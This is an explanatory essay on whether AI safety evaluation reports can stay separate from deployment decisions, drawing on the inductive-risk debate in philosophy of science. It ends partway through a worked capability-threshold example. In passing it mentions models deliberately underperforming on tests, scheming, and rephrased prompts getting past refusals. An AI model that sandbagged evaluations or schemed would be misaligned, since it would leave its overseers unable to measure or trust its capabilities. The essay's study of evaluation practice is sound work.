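# Whether AI safety evaluation reports can be kept separate from deployment decisions

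## How a safety test becomes a deployment decision

Companies that build large AI models test them before putting them to use. Besides checking ordinary skills such as coding and mathematics, they look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They write up the results, and someone at the company then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what precautions. This deployment decision covers use inside the company as well as release to the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how they make those decisions than about public releases.

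People who work on AI safety disagree about how far an evaluation report can be kept separate from the deployment decision. Some want the report to state only facts and leave every judgement about what is fair or worth the risk to whoever decides. Others think such judgements shape the report itself.

Three terms recur in the argument. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. A father assesses a risk when he drills into the ice on a frozen pond, measures its thickness and works out the chance that it will break under his children. Risk management means deciding what to do about a risk, including whether to accept it. The father manages the risk when he lets the children skate, keeps them near the bank or takes them home. Non-epistemic values are moral, political, commercial or personal values, as opposed to values such as accuracy that bear on truth alone. The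 father's fear for his children and his wish not to spoil their afternoon are non-epistemic values, while his preference for an accurate ruler is an epistemic one.

A 1983 US National Research Council report on regulating health hazards did much to shape the first two terms. It defined risk assessment as describing the harm that exposure to an environmental hazard might do to people, according to the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment*. Risk management involves "weighing policy alternatives", as LibreTexts' toxicology teaching text *Risk Assessment* puts it. Standards bodies often use "risk management" more broadly, for the whole process including assessment, but the argument about AI reports depends on the narrower sense.

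### One model, step by step

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, outlined how safety tests of a general-purpose model should lead to a deployment decision. Test results inform a risk assessment, which in turn informs decisions about training, deployment and security. This process involves many choices.

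The company must first choose which harms to worry about. M can write, code and answer questions in almost any field, so no list of its possible misuses could be complete. In practice, companies keep the list short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, compares the published safety frameworks of a dozen developers. Most of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and several cover AI that speeds up AI research. They give less attention to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Suppose M's developer focuses on one risk, that M would help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

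No one can test that directly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains that evaluators do not carry out biological attacks, so they have to measure something short of one. They can give M a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with agreed answers, to find out whether it knows the relevant laboratory science. Or they can run an uplift study, in which some volunteers plan an attack on paper with M's help, others do so without it, and the evaluators compare the two groups. Both results are proxies, because a high benchmark score is evidence of knowledge and a faster plan is evidence of help with planning, but a person with the knowledge and the plan would still have to make the weapon.

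The evaluators then run the tests, and the results depend partly on whether M's safeguards are on. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its users, restricting access and protecting the model from theft. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing both with and without safeguards, since tests without them show the worst case and tests with them show whether they work. According to the post, most companies reported only one of the two. Results also depend on how requests are worded. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes of phrasing moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent.

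If the volunteers who had M produced better plans than the others, the evaluators still have to work out why. Those volunteers may have known more biology. In a RAND study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), as CSET summarises it, differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. A search engine might also have helped just as much. A poor result is even harder to interpret. Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *Safety by Measurement* that a test can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, because the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

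At this point somebody writes an evaluation report, which states what the evaluators tested in the model, how they tested it, and what they found. The report may come from the company's own testing team or from an outside laboratory with access to the model.

Next the company compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards or other action. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes such policies as nested if-then commitments. For example, M's developer might have promised that if a model can give novices meaningful help towards a biological weapon, the company will tighten security, control deployment and monitor use in real time. The comparison is sometimes inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers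 in 2025 could not rule out that further testing would show their new models to be over a threshold, so they applied the heightened safeguards as a precaution.

A threshold of this kind measures ability, which is only a stand-in for risk. Ziosi and colleagues contrast it with US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, whereas AI developers mostly set their own thresholds, and few express them as a probability of harm.

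Suppose M is over the threshold. The company trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and asks skilled testers to try to get past these safeguards, which some of them probably will. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, so it suggests combining several imperfect safeguards.

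The company now has to estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards. Safety engineers traditionally combine the severity of a harm with its likelihood. Many harms from AI have too little history to provide a likelihood, and developers increasingly estimate marginal risk, the risk that M adds to what already exists. This estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues list developers' use of human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. M may add almost no risk if a rival already sells something similar, but a good deal if nobody does.

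The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, meaning whether it is willing to let the risk stand given the benefits and the alternatives. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. M's developer has no comparable figures. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is also no settled way to combine a model's biological risk with its other risks, or to say whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out the whole model. If the company finds the risk too high, it can add safeguards and assess again. If it finds the risk acceptable, it decides whether to release M to everyone at once, to vetted customers, in stages, or only to its own staff.

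Most readers see the whole sequence in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model. It usually covers test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing the model. An evaluation report may be part of the system card or a separate document. A few developers have also begun to write safety cases for particular risks. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step that its system is safe enough for a particular use and setting, and gives evidence for each step.

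| Step | Usual document | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms and set the thresholds | The company's safety policy, restated in the system card | The developer |
| Choose, run and interpret the tests | Evaluation report | The developer's testing team or an outside evaluator |
| Compare results with the threshold and judge the safeguards | System card | The developer |
| Estimate the remaining risk and judge whether it is acceptable | Safety case if there is one, otherwise the system card | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers |
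| Decide on deployment | System card, which gives the reasons | The developer's management |

### Documents, people and values

Whether the report can be separate from the decision is actually three questions, and much confusion comes from answering one and assuming the others are settled.

Keeping an evaluation separate from a deployment decision raises three questions. The first is whether the findings can be set out in their own document, completed before anyone decides. According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the 1983 report on health hazards recommended that agencies publish written risk assessments before making regulatory decisions, and that scientists from outside the agency review them. The second is whether the people who test can be independent of the orders and pay of those who decide. The third is whether anyone can choose tests, weigh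 results and draw conclusions without relying on moral, political or commercial judgements.

Suppose an independent laboratory tests M and publishes its own report, which concludes that M is below the threshold for biological risk. M's developer chose that threshold, and its management may have considered lost sales when doing so. If management had set the threshold low enough, the laboratory would have reached the opposite conclusion from the same scores. The laboratory's independence protects its measurements from the developer's commercial interests but doesn't protect the choice of threshold.

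A lone engineer at a small firm might test a product using a regulator's protocol and limit, then decide whether to ship it. One person does everything and may well record it all in a single document. Yet the engineer's commercial interests have less room to affect the verdict than management's did in the case of the independent laboratory.

When safety evaluations and deployment decisions are documented separately, it can also become impossible to trace the link between them. Google DeepMind had published a safety case arguing that its models lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to secretly pursue their own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers read it alongside the company's safety framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still could not tell whether the safety case had contributed to the decision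 to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only research. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) sets out a reporting checklist on which evaluators would name the specific decisions their results inform and the outcomes that would trigger an action, such as releasing or withholding the model. This would make the link traceable, but it would also put part of the decision rule in the report.

Even when different people run the safety evaluation and make the deployment decision, the decision-maker still depends on the evaluators. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists questions for an executive who relies on a safety case. One is how the decision would change if a risk the executive had accepted on the technical team's word turned out to be one the team had not adequately understood either. In such a case, the executive signs the decision, but the technical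 team made the real judgement about the risk, if anyone did.

### The case for separation and the case against it

People who want to keep the report separate from the decision first argue that a virologist has no special authority to say how much danger the public should accept for a useful product. If she settles that question in a technical report, she takes it away from the people who are accountable for it.

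People who disagree can also use the same report of evidence. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) summarises the science for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* similarly proposes that companies write risk reports that gather the strongest evidence for and against danger and need not commit to a level of risk. The post raises the concern that researchers who set out to argue that a model is safe will become worse at noticing that it is not, especially at a company that would probably proceed anyway. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* adds a political reason for separating evaluation from debates over its use, which is that opponents of regulation can point to the ties between policy advocates and the evaluation companies that stand to gain from new rules. A clearer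 separation would give those opponents less to criticise.

Levy and Perl give this view its most exact form. In their scheme, a public authority first sets δ, the highest failure rate it will accept, and ε, the range of conditions within which the system must keep working. Levy and Perl say that δ is a value judgement, which engineers cannot derive from data. Engineers then sample the system's behaviour within ε, compute an upper bound on its true failure rate at a stated level of statistical confidence, and certify the system if and only if that bound is no greater than δ. Their example is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, with δ set at one failure in a billion operating hours. This is a proof of concept, and they certified no real car. The scheme is attractive because an identifiable authority makes the value judgement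 and puts it on the public record before the test begins, and the engineer who runs the test cannot change it to suit the result.

The opposing camp grants that a report can omit recommendations but denies that such a report is free of values. Before M's evaluators began writing, somebody had chosen to examine biological weapons rather than surveillance, and to test planning rather than laboratory skill, based on some idea of which harms matter most. Grey and Segerie remark that to create a benchmark is in effect to say "this is what we think is important to measure". Levy and Perl themselves list the subjective judgement in setting δ and ε among the threats to their method, since a badly drawn ε would produce a certificate for the wrong conditions. The Redwood post also concedes that whoever compiles a risk report must decide which evidence is important.

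On this view, values also enter through the standard of proof. Suppose the uplift study of M was small and would have missed a real effect one time in five. Whether the evaluators may still write "we found that M gives no meaningful help" seems to depend on how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. A neutral tone does not remove the problem, because readers will act on the sentence. The Redwood Research post raises a version of this objection to its own proposal. Evidence is sparse and companies control much of the search for it, so a report that only compiles evidence may leave the impression that there is no compelling sign of danger, which sounds like permission to proceed. By contrast, a company that had to argue that its model was safe would have to stop if it could not. The post agrees that the burden of proof belongs on developers, but expects that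 in practice they would just write bad safety cases.

Critics of separation think safety cases give them their strongest argument. Arguing that M is safe enough requires some idea of how much safety is enough, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls for consensus on the "bar" that a safety case must meet. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes requiring developers to identify and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and halting development if they cannot. The critics want evaluators to treat value judgements the same way and to state them beside the results, so that readers who would have set a different threshold can see which one was used.

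## Philosophical arguments on whether evidence can be reported without values

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a researcher can report what her evidence shows without making moral or practical judgements. The value-free ideal is the view that non-epistemic values should not influence how scientists weigh evidence and draw conclusions. Many of its defenders also hold that scientists can achieve this, at least in principle.

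The value-free ideal allows values to influence some parts of science. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, recounts how philosophers, facing the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s, separated the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with ideas, from the context of justification, in which they test them, and held that only reason and evidence belonged in the second. A chemist may study a pesticide because she worries about farm workers, and she may rule out some experiments on ethical grounds, but the ideal requires her to set her values aside when she says what her results show.

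### Rudner's argument

The classic argument against the ideal of value-free science is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), where "qua" means "in the role of". Rudner thought earlier critics had relied on arguments that were too easy to answer. They had pointed out that doing science presupposes that knowledge is worth having, that scientists choose problems they care about, and that scientists have prejudices like everyone else. Defenders of the ideal could reply that people decide to do science and choose its problems before the science begins, and that prejudice is a failing a good scientist tries to overcome. Rudner wanted an argument that would hold even for a scientist with no failings.

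He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job, even though evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. To accept one, a scientist must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists make value judgements in the course of doing science. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

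Rudner argued that we want a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, because people will die if we are wrong. We want less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered this.

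Statisticians face the same choice when they pick a significance level. A researcher who uses the 5 per cent level will wrongly detect an effect in about one of every twenty tests where no effect exists. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about this level or the other two in common use.

Rudner said he was analysing the logic of science, not describing the habits of scientists, so a chemist who says she never thinks about consequences is not a counterexample. On his view, she has still decided how much evidence is enough, but without noticing. He thought that making this decision unknowingly made her less objective, and that scientists would become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make.

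### How the cost of an error sets the standard of proof

Rudner did not give a formula, but one is easy to derive for a yes-or-no verdict. Let p be the probability that a danger is present. Let M be the loss from missing a danger that is present (in this section M is a loss, not a model), and let F be the loss from a false alarm. Assume for now that a correct verdict causes no loss.

| Verdict | Cost if the danger is present | Cost if it is absent | Expected cost |
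|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a danger" | 0 | F | (1 − p)F |
| "There is no danger" | M | 0 | pM |

It is better to declare the danger when (1 − p)F is smaller than pM. That is the same as saying that F is smaller than p(F + M), which gives the rule:

declare the danger when p > F/(F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for announcing danger is a probability of 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Suppose that two careful researchers study the same evidence and both conclude that the probability of danger is 0.2. The one who thinks the errors are equally bad announces that there is no danger, while the one who thinks a miss is nine times worse announces that there is. Someone who read only their verdicts would assume that one of them had misread the evidence, even though they agree about it.

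The simple rule ignores the consequences of correct verdicts. Dressel (2022) derives a more general rule in *Inductive risk*. Let a be how much better it is to stay quiet than to raise the alarm when there is no danger, and let b be how much better it is to raise the alarm than to stay quiet when there is. The bar for raising the alarm is then a/(a + b). For example, suppose recalling a drug does 1 unit of harm whether or not the drug is toxic, while leaving it on sale does 9 units if it is toxic and none if it is safe. Then a is 1 and b is 9 − 1 = 8, so the bar is 1/9, or about 0.11. Dressel prefers this kind of calculation to the usual slogan that worse consequences call for more evidence, because nobody can work out from the slogan how much more.

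### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

The two researchers would have caused less confusion if they had both written "0.2". In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) granted that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis requires value judgements. He concluded that scientists should do neither, and should instead report how probable each hypothesis is given the available evidence.

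Jeffrey's main example was a batch of polio vaccine. A laboratory tests a sample, finds no active virus, and has to say whether the whole batch is clean. Nobody can tell from the words "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. Suppose there is a 0.02 chance that the batch is contaminated. A physician who thinks that infecting a child is 999 times worse than wasting a batch should accept at most a 0.001 chance of contamination, so she should throw the batch away. A vet who thinks that infecting a monkey is only nine times worse than wasting a batch has a threshold of 0.1, so he should use it. A single verdict from the laboratory would be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey noted that adopting the strictest standard anyone might need does not help, because it would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for a scientific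 law, which people will use for purposes that no one could list in advance.

Jeffrey made the same point with the example of a frozen lake. A skater believes there is a 0.2 chance that he will fall through the ice. If a soaking would be as bad for him as an afternoon's skating would be good, he should skate. If it would be nine times as bad, he should stay on the bank, even though his belief about the ice is the same. On Jeffrey's proposal, the scientist supplies the probability, and the skater weighs the outcomes and decides whether to skate.

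Rudner had already answered this proposal in 1953. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is p is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, then so does reporting probabilities. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when the hypotheses are about probabilities. Douglas later objected that this starts a regress, since the scientist would need a probability for her probability, then a probability for that, and so on.

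Jeffrey conceded that three difficulties "may be fatal" to his own view. It needed a satisfactory theory of how far evidence supports a hypothesis, which nobody had. It would be hard to put into practice. It also looked very different from ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability. But he insisted that these difficulties did not support the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

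Rudner's answer is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose one analyst reports a probability of 0.18 and another reports 0.22, because one of them checked for more sources of error before stopping. Deciding when to stop was a judgement that might have depended on what was at stake. But either number would indicate danger to a reader with a threshold of 0.1 and no danger to a reader with a threshold of 0.5. The judgement affects only readers whose threshold falls between 0.18 and 0.22. If the analyst had published only a verdict, she would have imposed her own threshold on every reader. A report that gives a probability therefore leaves its author much less power over the reader's decision, as long as the evidence is good enough to narrow the probability to a small range.

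The form a report must take also matters. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but tries to defend his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. For instance, if a ministry asks for risks labelled "low", "medium" or "high", an adviser with a probability of 0.2 has to choose a label, and officials who read "low" will not know how close the probability was to "medium".

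### Accepting a claim without acting on it

Isaac Levi rejected both positions in a 1960 paper, later reprinted in a collection of his essays as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984). He thought that scientists do accept and reject hypotheses, and that they can do so without consulting their preferences or values. According to Audi's *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (1982), Levi compared Jeffrey's solution to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis".

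Levi's reply to Rudner depends on a distinction between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it. A person can accept that a star is ten billion years old without any practical aim, and so with no practical harm to weigh. Levi agreed that a scientist needs some minimum probability before she accepts a hypothesis. But her own values, or those of the people she works for, need not determine that minimum, because the rules of scientific inference might determine it instead. Committing herself to those rules by becoming a scientist may well be a value judgement, but she need not make any more after that. Levi's *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (1962) went on to examine the opposing idea, which some writers had drawn from modern statistics, that accepting a claim is just acting on it in pursuit of some objective.

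Audi uses Rudner's own example to defend the distinction between accepting a hypothesis and acting on it. A scientist might accept that a drug is not toxic and hope that it will be widely used one day, but still refuse to support its general use until she has tested it further. She has judged as a scientist that the hypothesis meets the standard of her field, and as a responsible person that no one should give the drug to patients yet. In Audi's words, "One may embrace before one is ready to trust." He adds that Rudner never showed that the scientist needs any standard beyond the one she had already adopted, quite possibly on purely epistemic grounds.

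Levi's 1960 paper left open whether the rules of inference would give every investigator the same minimum probability for accepting a claim. Audi uses a well-known lottery puzzle to show that a fixed number cannot be the whole standard. Suppose a scientist accepts anything with a probability of at least 0.999. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, so the scientist will accept of each ticket that it will lose, while also accepting that one of them will win.

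Under the error-cost rule, someone who applies a fixed standard, accepting a hypothesis only when its probability exceeds 0.99, acts as if accepting a false hypothesis were 99 times worse than failing to accept a true one. Levi can reply that the harm being weighed is to knowledge and has nothing to do with patients. In later work he used a number between 0 and 1 to measure an inquirer's boldness, or how far she will risk error to learn something, and she can choose that number without thinking about drugs.

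That seems to be a good defence of the scientist who writes the report, but it does little to protect her readers. If she applies the 0.99 standard to the hypothesis that a drug is toxic, she can honestly write "we did not find that the drug is toxic" when the probability that it is toxic is 0.9. Her colleagues know what "find" means in their field, but a physician may not, and may give the drug to a patient because of that sentence. To keep acceptance separate from action, the scientist has to tell her readers which standard she used, and preferably the probability as well.

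### Choices made inside a study

Rudner, Jeffrey and Levi argued about the conclusions of studies. Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and in a 2009 book, and extended it to the choices researchers make before they reach a conclusion. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright 2019) lists several choices that neither logic nor the data settles. A researcher has to define her terms, pick a model and its parameters, choose a method of analysis, and decide when to stop collecting data. Changing any of these choices can make one kind of error more likely and another less likely.

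Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to 50 rats, keeps 50 more as controls, and asks a pathologist to examine their livers without telling her which rats had the chemical. She sees clear tumours in 6 of the exposed rats and 3 of the controls. In another 9 exposed rats and 1 control, the cells look odd, and competent pathologists could disagree about them. If she classes these doubtful cases as normal, the count is 6 against 3, a difference that could easily arise by chance. If she classes them as tumours, the count is 15 against 4, which would rarely arise by chance. She has to choose how to class doubtful cases before anyone can do the statistics. Classing them as tumours will lead to more false alarms, and classing them as normal will lead to more missed dangers.

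This is awkward for Jeffrey because an analyst who computes a probability from 15 against 4 has adopted the pathologist's policy along with her data, and a reader who weighs the errors differently cannot undo it. The pathologist could help by publishing the doubtful cases separately, so that readers could calculate the probability both ways. That works for a single choice about cells, but Dressel doubts that it works in general, because outsiders usually have only a rough idea of what a study would have found if the researchers had used another model.

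Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play, to try to stop dishonest researchers from using them to justify whatever finding they like. Values play a direct role when a scientist believes something because it would be good if it were true. They play an indirect role when they help her decide how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Douglas allows only the indirect role when a scientist is deciding what to believe. The pathologist may lean towards "tumour" because missing a carcinogen would be serious, but not towards "normal" because she would like the chemical to be harmless.

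*The scope of inductive risk* (Magnus 2021) distinguishes two sets of values. One set concerns how good or bad it is to believe a claim if it is true, and if it is false. The other concerns how good or bad it would be for the claim to be true. The two can conflict. A patient with cancer is better off believing that she has it, because then she can get treatment, but she would much rather not have it. On Magnus's account, only the values attached to believing should affect how much evidence she requires.

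Dressel argues that Douglas's restriction is still too weak. When a miss is a million times worse than a false alarm, a scientist needs a probability of only about one in a million to declare a danger, and few studies could push the probability below that. She will therefore declare a danger whatever she finds, even though her values have played only an indirect role. Dressel also considers errors that do some good, such as a patient's false belief in a placebo. Somebody who preferred the false belief to the truth could weigh the consequences as Douglas describes and accept the claim when the evidence was poor but reject it when the evidence was strong. Dressel admits that such cases may be rare, but they show that a scientist can follow Douglas's rule and still believe what she prefers.

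A more ordinary problem is that several people may each add caution for the same risk. Suppose the most accurate estimate of a risk is 0.06, but a cautious pathologist and a cautious statistician together raise the reported figure to 0.12. A regulator with a threshold of 0.1 will raise the alarm, although she would not have done so on the accurate figure, and her threshold already included all the caution she wanted. A pathologist who adjusts her numbers for safety therefore has to tell the people who will use them.

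### Hedged findings and the ideal reasoner

Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 with a proposal related to Jeffrey's. Hicks and colleagues group him with those who think scientists can escape the argument by not fully accepting doubtful conclusions and reporting qualified claims instead. Some statements, such as "coal burns", are certain enough that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong before making them. A researcher can make a doubtful claim more certain by weakening it. She might replace "this chemical causes cancer in people" with "if people respond as rats do, and if the effect grows in proportion to the dose, then the chemical will cause between 1 and 40 extra cancers per million people exposed". Readers who doubt one of the conditions can set the conclusion aside.

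Betz wanted to protect readers' freedom to decide how to live. He argued that people rely on science when they make these decisions, so scientists who work their own moral assumptions into their findings partly make the decisions for them.

A researcher can always make a claim less likely to be wrong by making it vaguer, but this also makes it less useful. An estimate of "somewhere between 0 and 1" covers every probability, so it helps no one. If she reports that a danger has a probability between 0.05 and 0.6, neither a reader with a threshold of 0.1 nor one with a threshold of 0.5 can tell whether the danger exceeds it. She could narrow the range by relying on assumptions that might be false, but she has to decide whether a more useful answer is worth the risk of error. Hicks and colleagues think this tension between being informative and avoiding error is the core of the argument from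 inductive risk. Dressel takes a middle position, accepting that scientists can sometimes hedge until no serious doubt remains but arguing that in many cases they could do so only by giving up meaningful results.

Hedging is still useful because an author can serve readers with different values without sharing those values, as long as she knows what they are. If her readers' thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5, for example, she can aim for an estimate narrow enough to serve them both without having an opinion about which threshold is right.

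Dressel's own defence starts from Rudner's claim that even a perfect scientist would have to make value judgements. He imagines an agent who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts the advancement of science ahead of everything else. She has to decide, say, whether to use a certain climate model. She estimates how likely the model is to give true results, works out what would follow for science and for the rest of the world from each way things could turn out, and puts a value on each consequence. Then she chooses a weight, T, between 0 and 1. She multiplies the scientific benefits by T and all the others by 1 − T. If she sets T at 1, she takes only the scientific benefits into account. Since she is free to do this, Dressel concludes that a perfect scientist need not use non-epistemic values. (He sets aside terms such as "climate impact", which nobody can define without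 judging which losses matter; such mixed claims raise a separate problem.)

One might object that setting T at 1 is itself a value judgement. If the choice of model could affect how a poison is regulated, the agent seems to be saying that a rise in cancer rates is none of her concern. Dressel replies that ignoring a consequence differs from intending it. A funding agency may ignore what a rejection will do to an applicant's career, but it may not set out to ruin him. Dressel says the agent assumes only that value-free choices are permissible, which anyone who holds the value-free ideal already believes. This reply will satisfy those people. Rudner's sympathisers will answer that a toxicologist has no right to ignore cancer rates, and the funding agency example does not show that she has.

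Dressel also concedes to the critics that values should settle the choice when two options are equally good for science. Betz had suggested that the scientist could roll a die, but Dressel thinks this would be irrational and blameworthy, because she could do some good in the world without harming science. Such ties are more common than they sound, since scientists can seldom defend a probability of 0.38 over 0.37 or 0.39, and can often honestly give only a range such as 0.3 to 0.4. When one option is better for science, the perfect scientist chooses it. A real scientist might sometimes face consequences so bad and so likely that she should choose the other, but Dressel says that she must then describe her choice as an ethical one and not as a scientific finding. He also thinks that national academies or research associations should decide in advance how much weight such considerations get,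 so that individual laboratories do not have to.

Dressel has shown that value judgements do not follow from the logic of inference alone. But his agent has perfect knowledge of the evidence and only the desires he gave her. His argument offers little help to a working scientist who has to interpret thirty unusual slides for a sponsor by a deadline, beyond the sensible advice to say so when her ethics changed the result.

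### Risk assessment and the public's values

Brian MacGillivray (2019) defended the ideal for risk assessors, in the spirit of the 1983 US report on health hazards often called the "Red Book". He argued that analysts should aim to make informative and reliable predictions, and that philosophers had been misled by treating science as a series of tests that each end in "accept" or "reject". An analyst who is unsure which model is right can run several and vary the parameters to see how much the results change. She can then put everything into a formal decision analysis where the values appear openly as numbers, so she no longer has to rely on what MacGillivray called "untutored introspection" about how bad a mistake would be.

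In their reply, Hicks and colleagues agree that formal methods are useful but deny that they settle every choice. Someone still has to decide which models to run and how many, which data to trust, and how to put health, income and the state of an ecosystem on a single scale. MacGillivray admitted that analysts can rarely give a full formal account of their uncertainty, and his critics point out that the disputed values affect how the remaining uncertainty is handled.

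MacGillivray also asked who gave scientists the authority to judge which social consequences are better than others. Hicks and colleagues answer that the values in a study need not be the scientist's own. They cite philosophers who think scientists should use values endorsed by the public or its representatives, such as an environmental agency's legal duty to protect human health. A scientist who does this acts somewhat like a political representative. This answers MacGillivray's worry about authority only where someone legitimate has said what the public's values are, and a general duty to protect health does not settle what a pathologist should do with a doubtful slide.

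Dressel considers two ways to fill the gap. Scientists could publish their value judgements and let readers who disagree ignore the study. This is practical, but it gives the public a say only after the judgements are made. Scientists could instead consult the people affected beforehand, for instance through citizen panels, and so give the public a real share in the judgements. Panels are slow and expensive, though, and can hardly rule on the hundreds of technical choices in a single study. Dressel suggests consulting intensively on studies closely tied to public decisions, drawing up general guidelines for the rest, and being open about what the guidelines don't cover.

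MacGillivray observed that regulators often have such guidelines already, in the form of legal rules and conventions that tell an analyst which method to use when she is uncertain. She can follow them without weighing any consequences. Hicks and colleagues accept this, but reply that the consequences then depend on whoever wrote the rules, who may not have considered the consequences of error. They draw a comparison with medical research, where it is often hard to work out what a patient must understand before she can consent to a trial, yet nobody concludes that doctors may stop asking for consent. Instead, universities and governments have set up training, guidelines and review boards, and Hicks and colleagues would like scientists to have similar help with the consequences of error.

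### Conventions, instruments and forgotten choices

Magnus, who co-wrote that reply with two others, later examined what happens when a scientist just follows the rules. He begins with a case where a scientist's personal stakes clearly mattered. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on excess stomach acid. Barry Marshall suspected a bacterium, on evidence that his colleagues found unconvincing. His research funding was about to run out, and without a breakthrough he would have had to look for work in private practice. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria, became ill, and in 2005 shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus thinks that Marshall and his more cautious colleagues were all reasonable, since Marshall had more to gain from being right and so was more willing to believe the hypothesis.

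Most scientific work is routine. A student applies the 5 per cent significance level because her teacher told her to, without knowing that it balances two kinds of error. A physicist orders a Geiger counter from a catalogue without knowing why its makers designed it as they did. A technician in a hospital laboratory produces blood results with standard machines and chemicals, and any other competent technician would have reported much the same. According to Magnus, it would be wrong to say that these people are making value judgements or that their results reflect their own values.

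Magnus does not conclude that the results are free of values. Someone who believes a result still risks being wrong, and epistemology cannot determine how much risk is worth taking for how much knowledge. In these cases other people struck the balance, perhaps statisticians elsewhere in the field, a committee, or the engineers who designed the instrument decades ago. A long-standing practice can carry on the values of people whose reasons everyone has forgotten. Magnus calls this value inertia, a term he borrows from Per Wikman-Svahn. Sometimes the balance reflects no one's values, because a manufacturer rushed a product out, others copied it, and nobody considered the errors.

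This partly reconciles Levi with Rudner. Levi was right that a scientist can apply her field's standard without making a value judgement of her own, but Rudner was right that the standard strikes a balance between errors whether or not she knows it. Readers can therefore believe a technician who sincerely says that she has reported only the facts, and still have reason to ask who set the standard and for what purpose. For example, a laboratory might have chosen its cut-off for a screening test, where a false alarm means one more appointment for the patient, and a surgeon might now be using it to decide whether to operate.

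Magnus wants institutions to have the means to re-examine a practice when people's values change or when people start using it for something new, but he does not want scientists to reopen every such question. A person who weighed the consequences of every belief would also have to weigh the consequences of her beliefs about those consequences, and would never finish. An institution that kept revisiting every convention, or a discipline that refused to trust any off-the-shelf instrument, would have the same problem.

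## Where values enter an AI capability test, with a worked example

The pathologist in the rat study had to decide how to classify doubtful cells before anyone could do the statistics. People who test an AI model for a dangerous ability make many similar decisions, and an invented example shows how much can depend on them.

Suppose a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can complete a certain hazardous task in at least 20 per cent of attempts. Evaluators switch off the model's safeguards, give it the task in 40 independent trials, and count 6 successes. Has the model reached the capability threshold?

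The simplest estimate of the model's success rate is 6/40, or 15 per cent. With only 40 trials, this estimate is uncertain, because a model with a long-run success rate of 10 or 25 per cent could easily succeed 6 times. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a common way to express this uncertainty when counts are small, contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/40) of the observed 0.15. Here it runs from about 7 to about 29 per cent.

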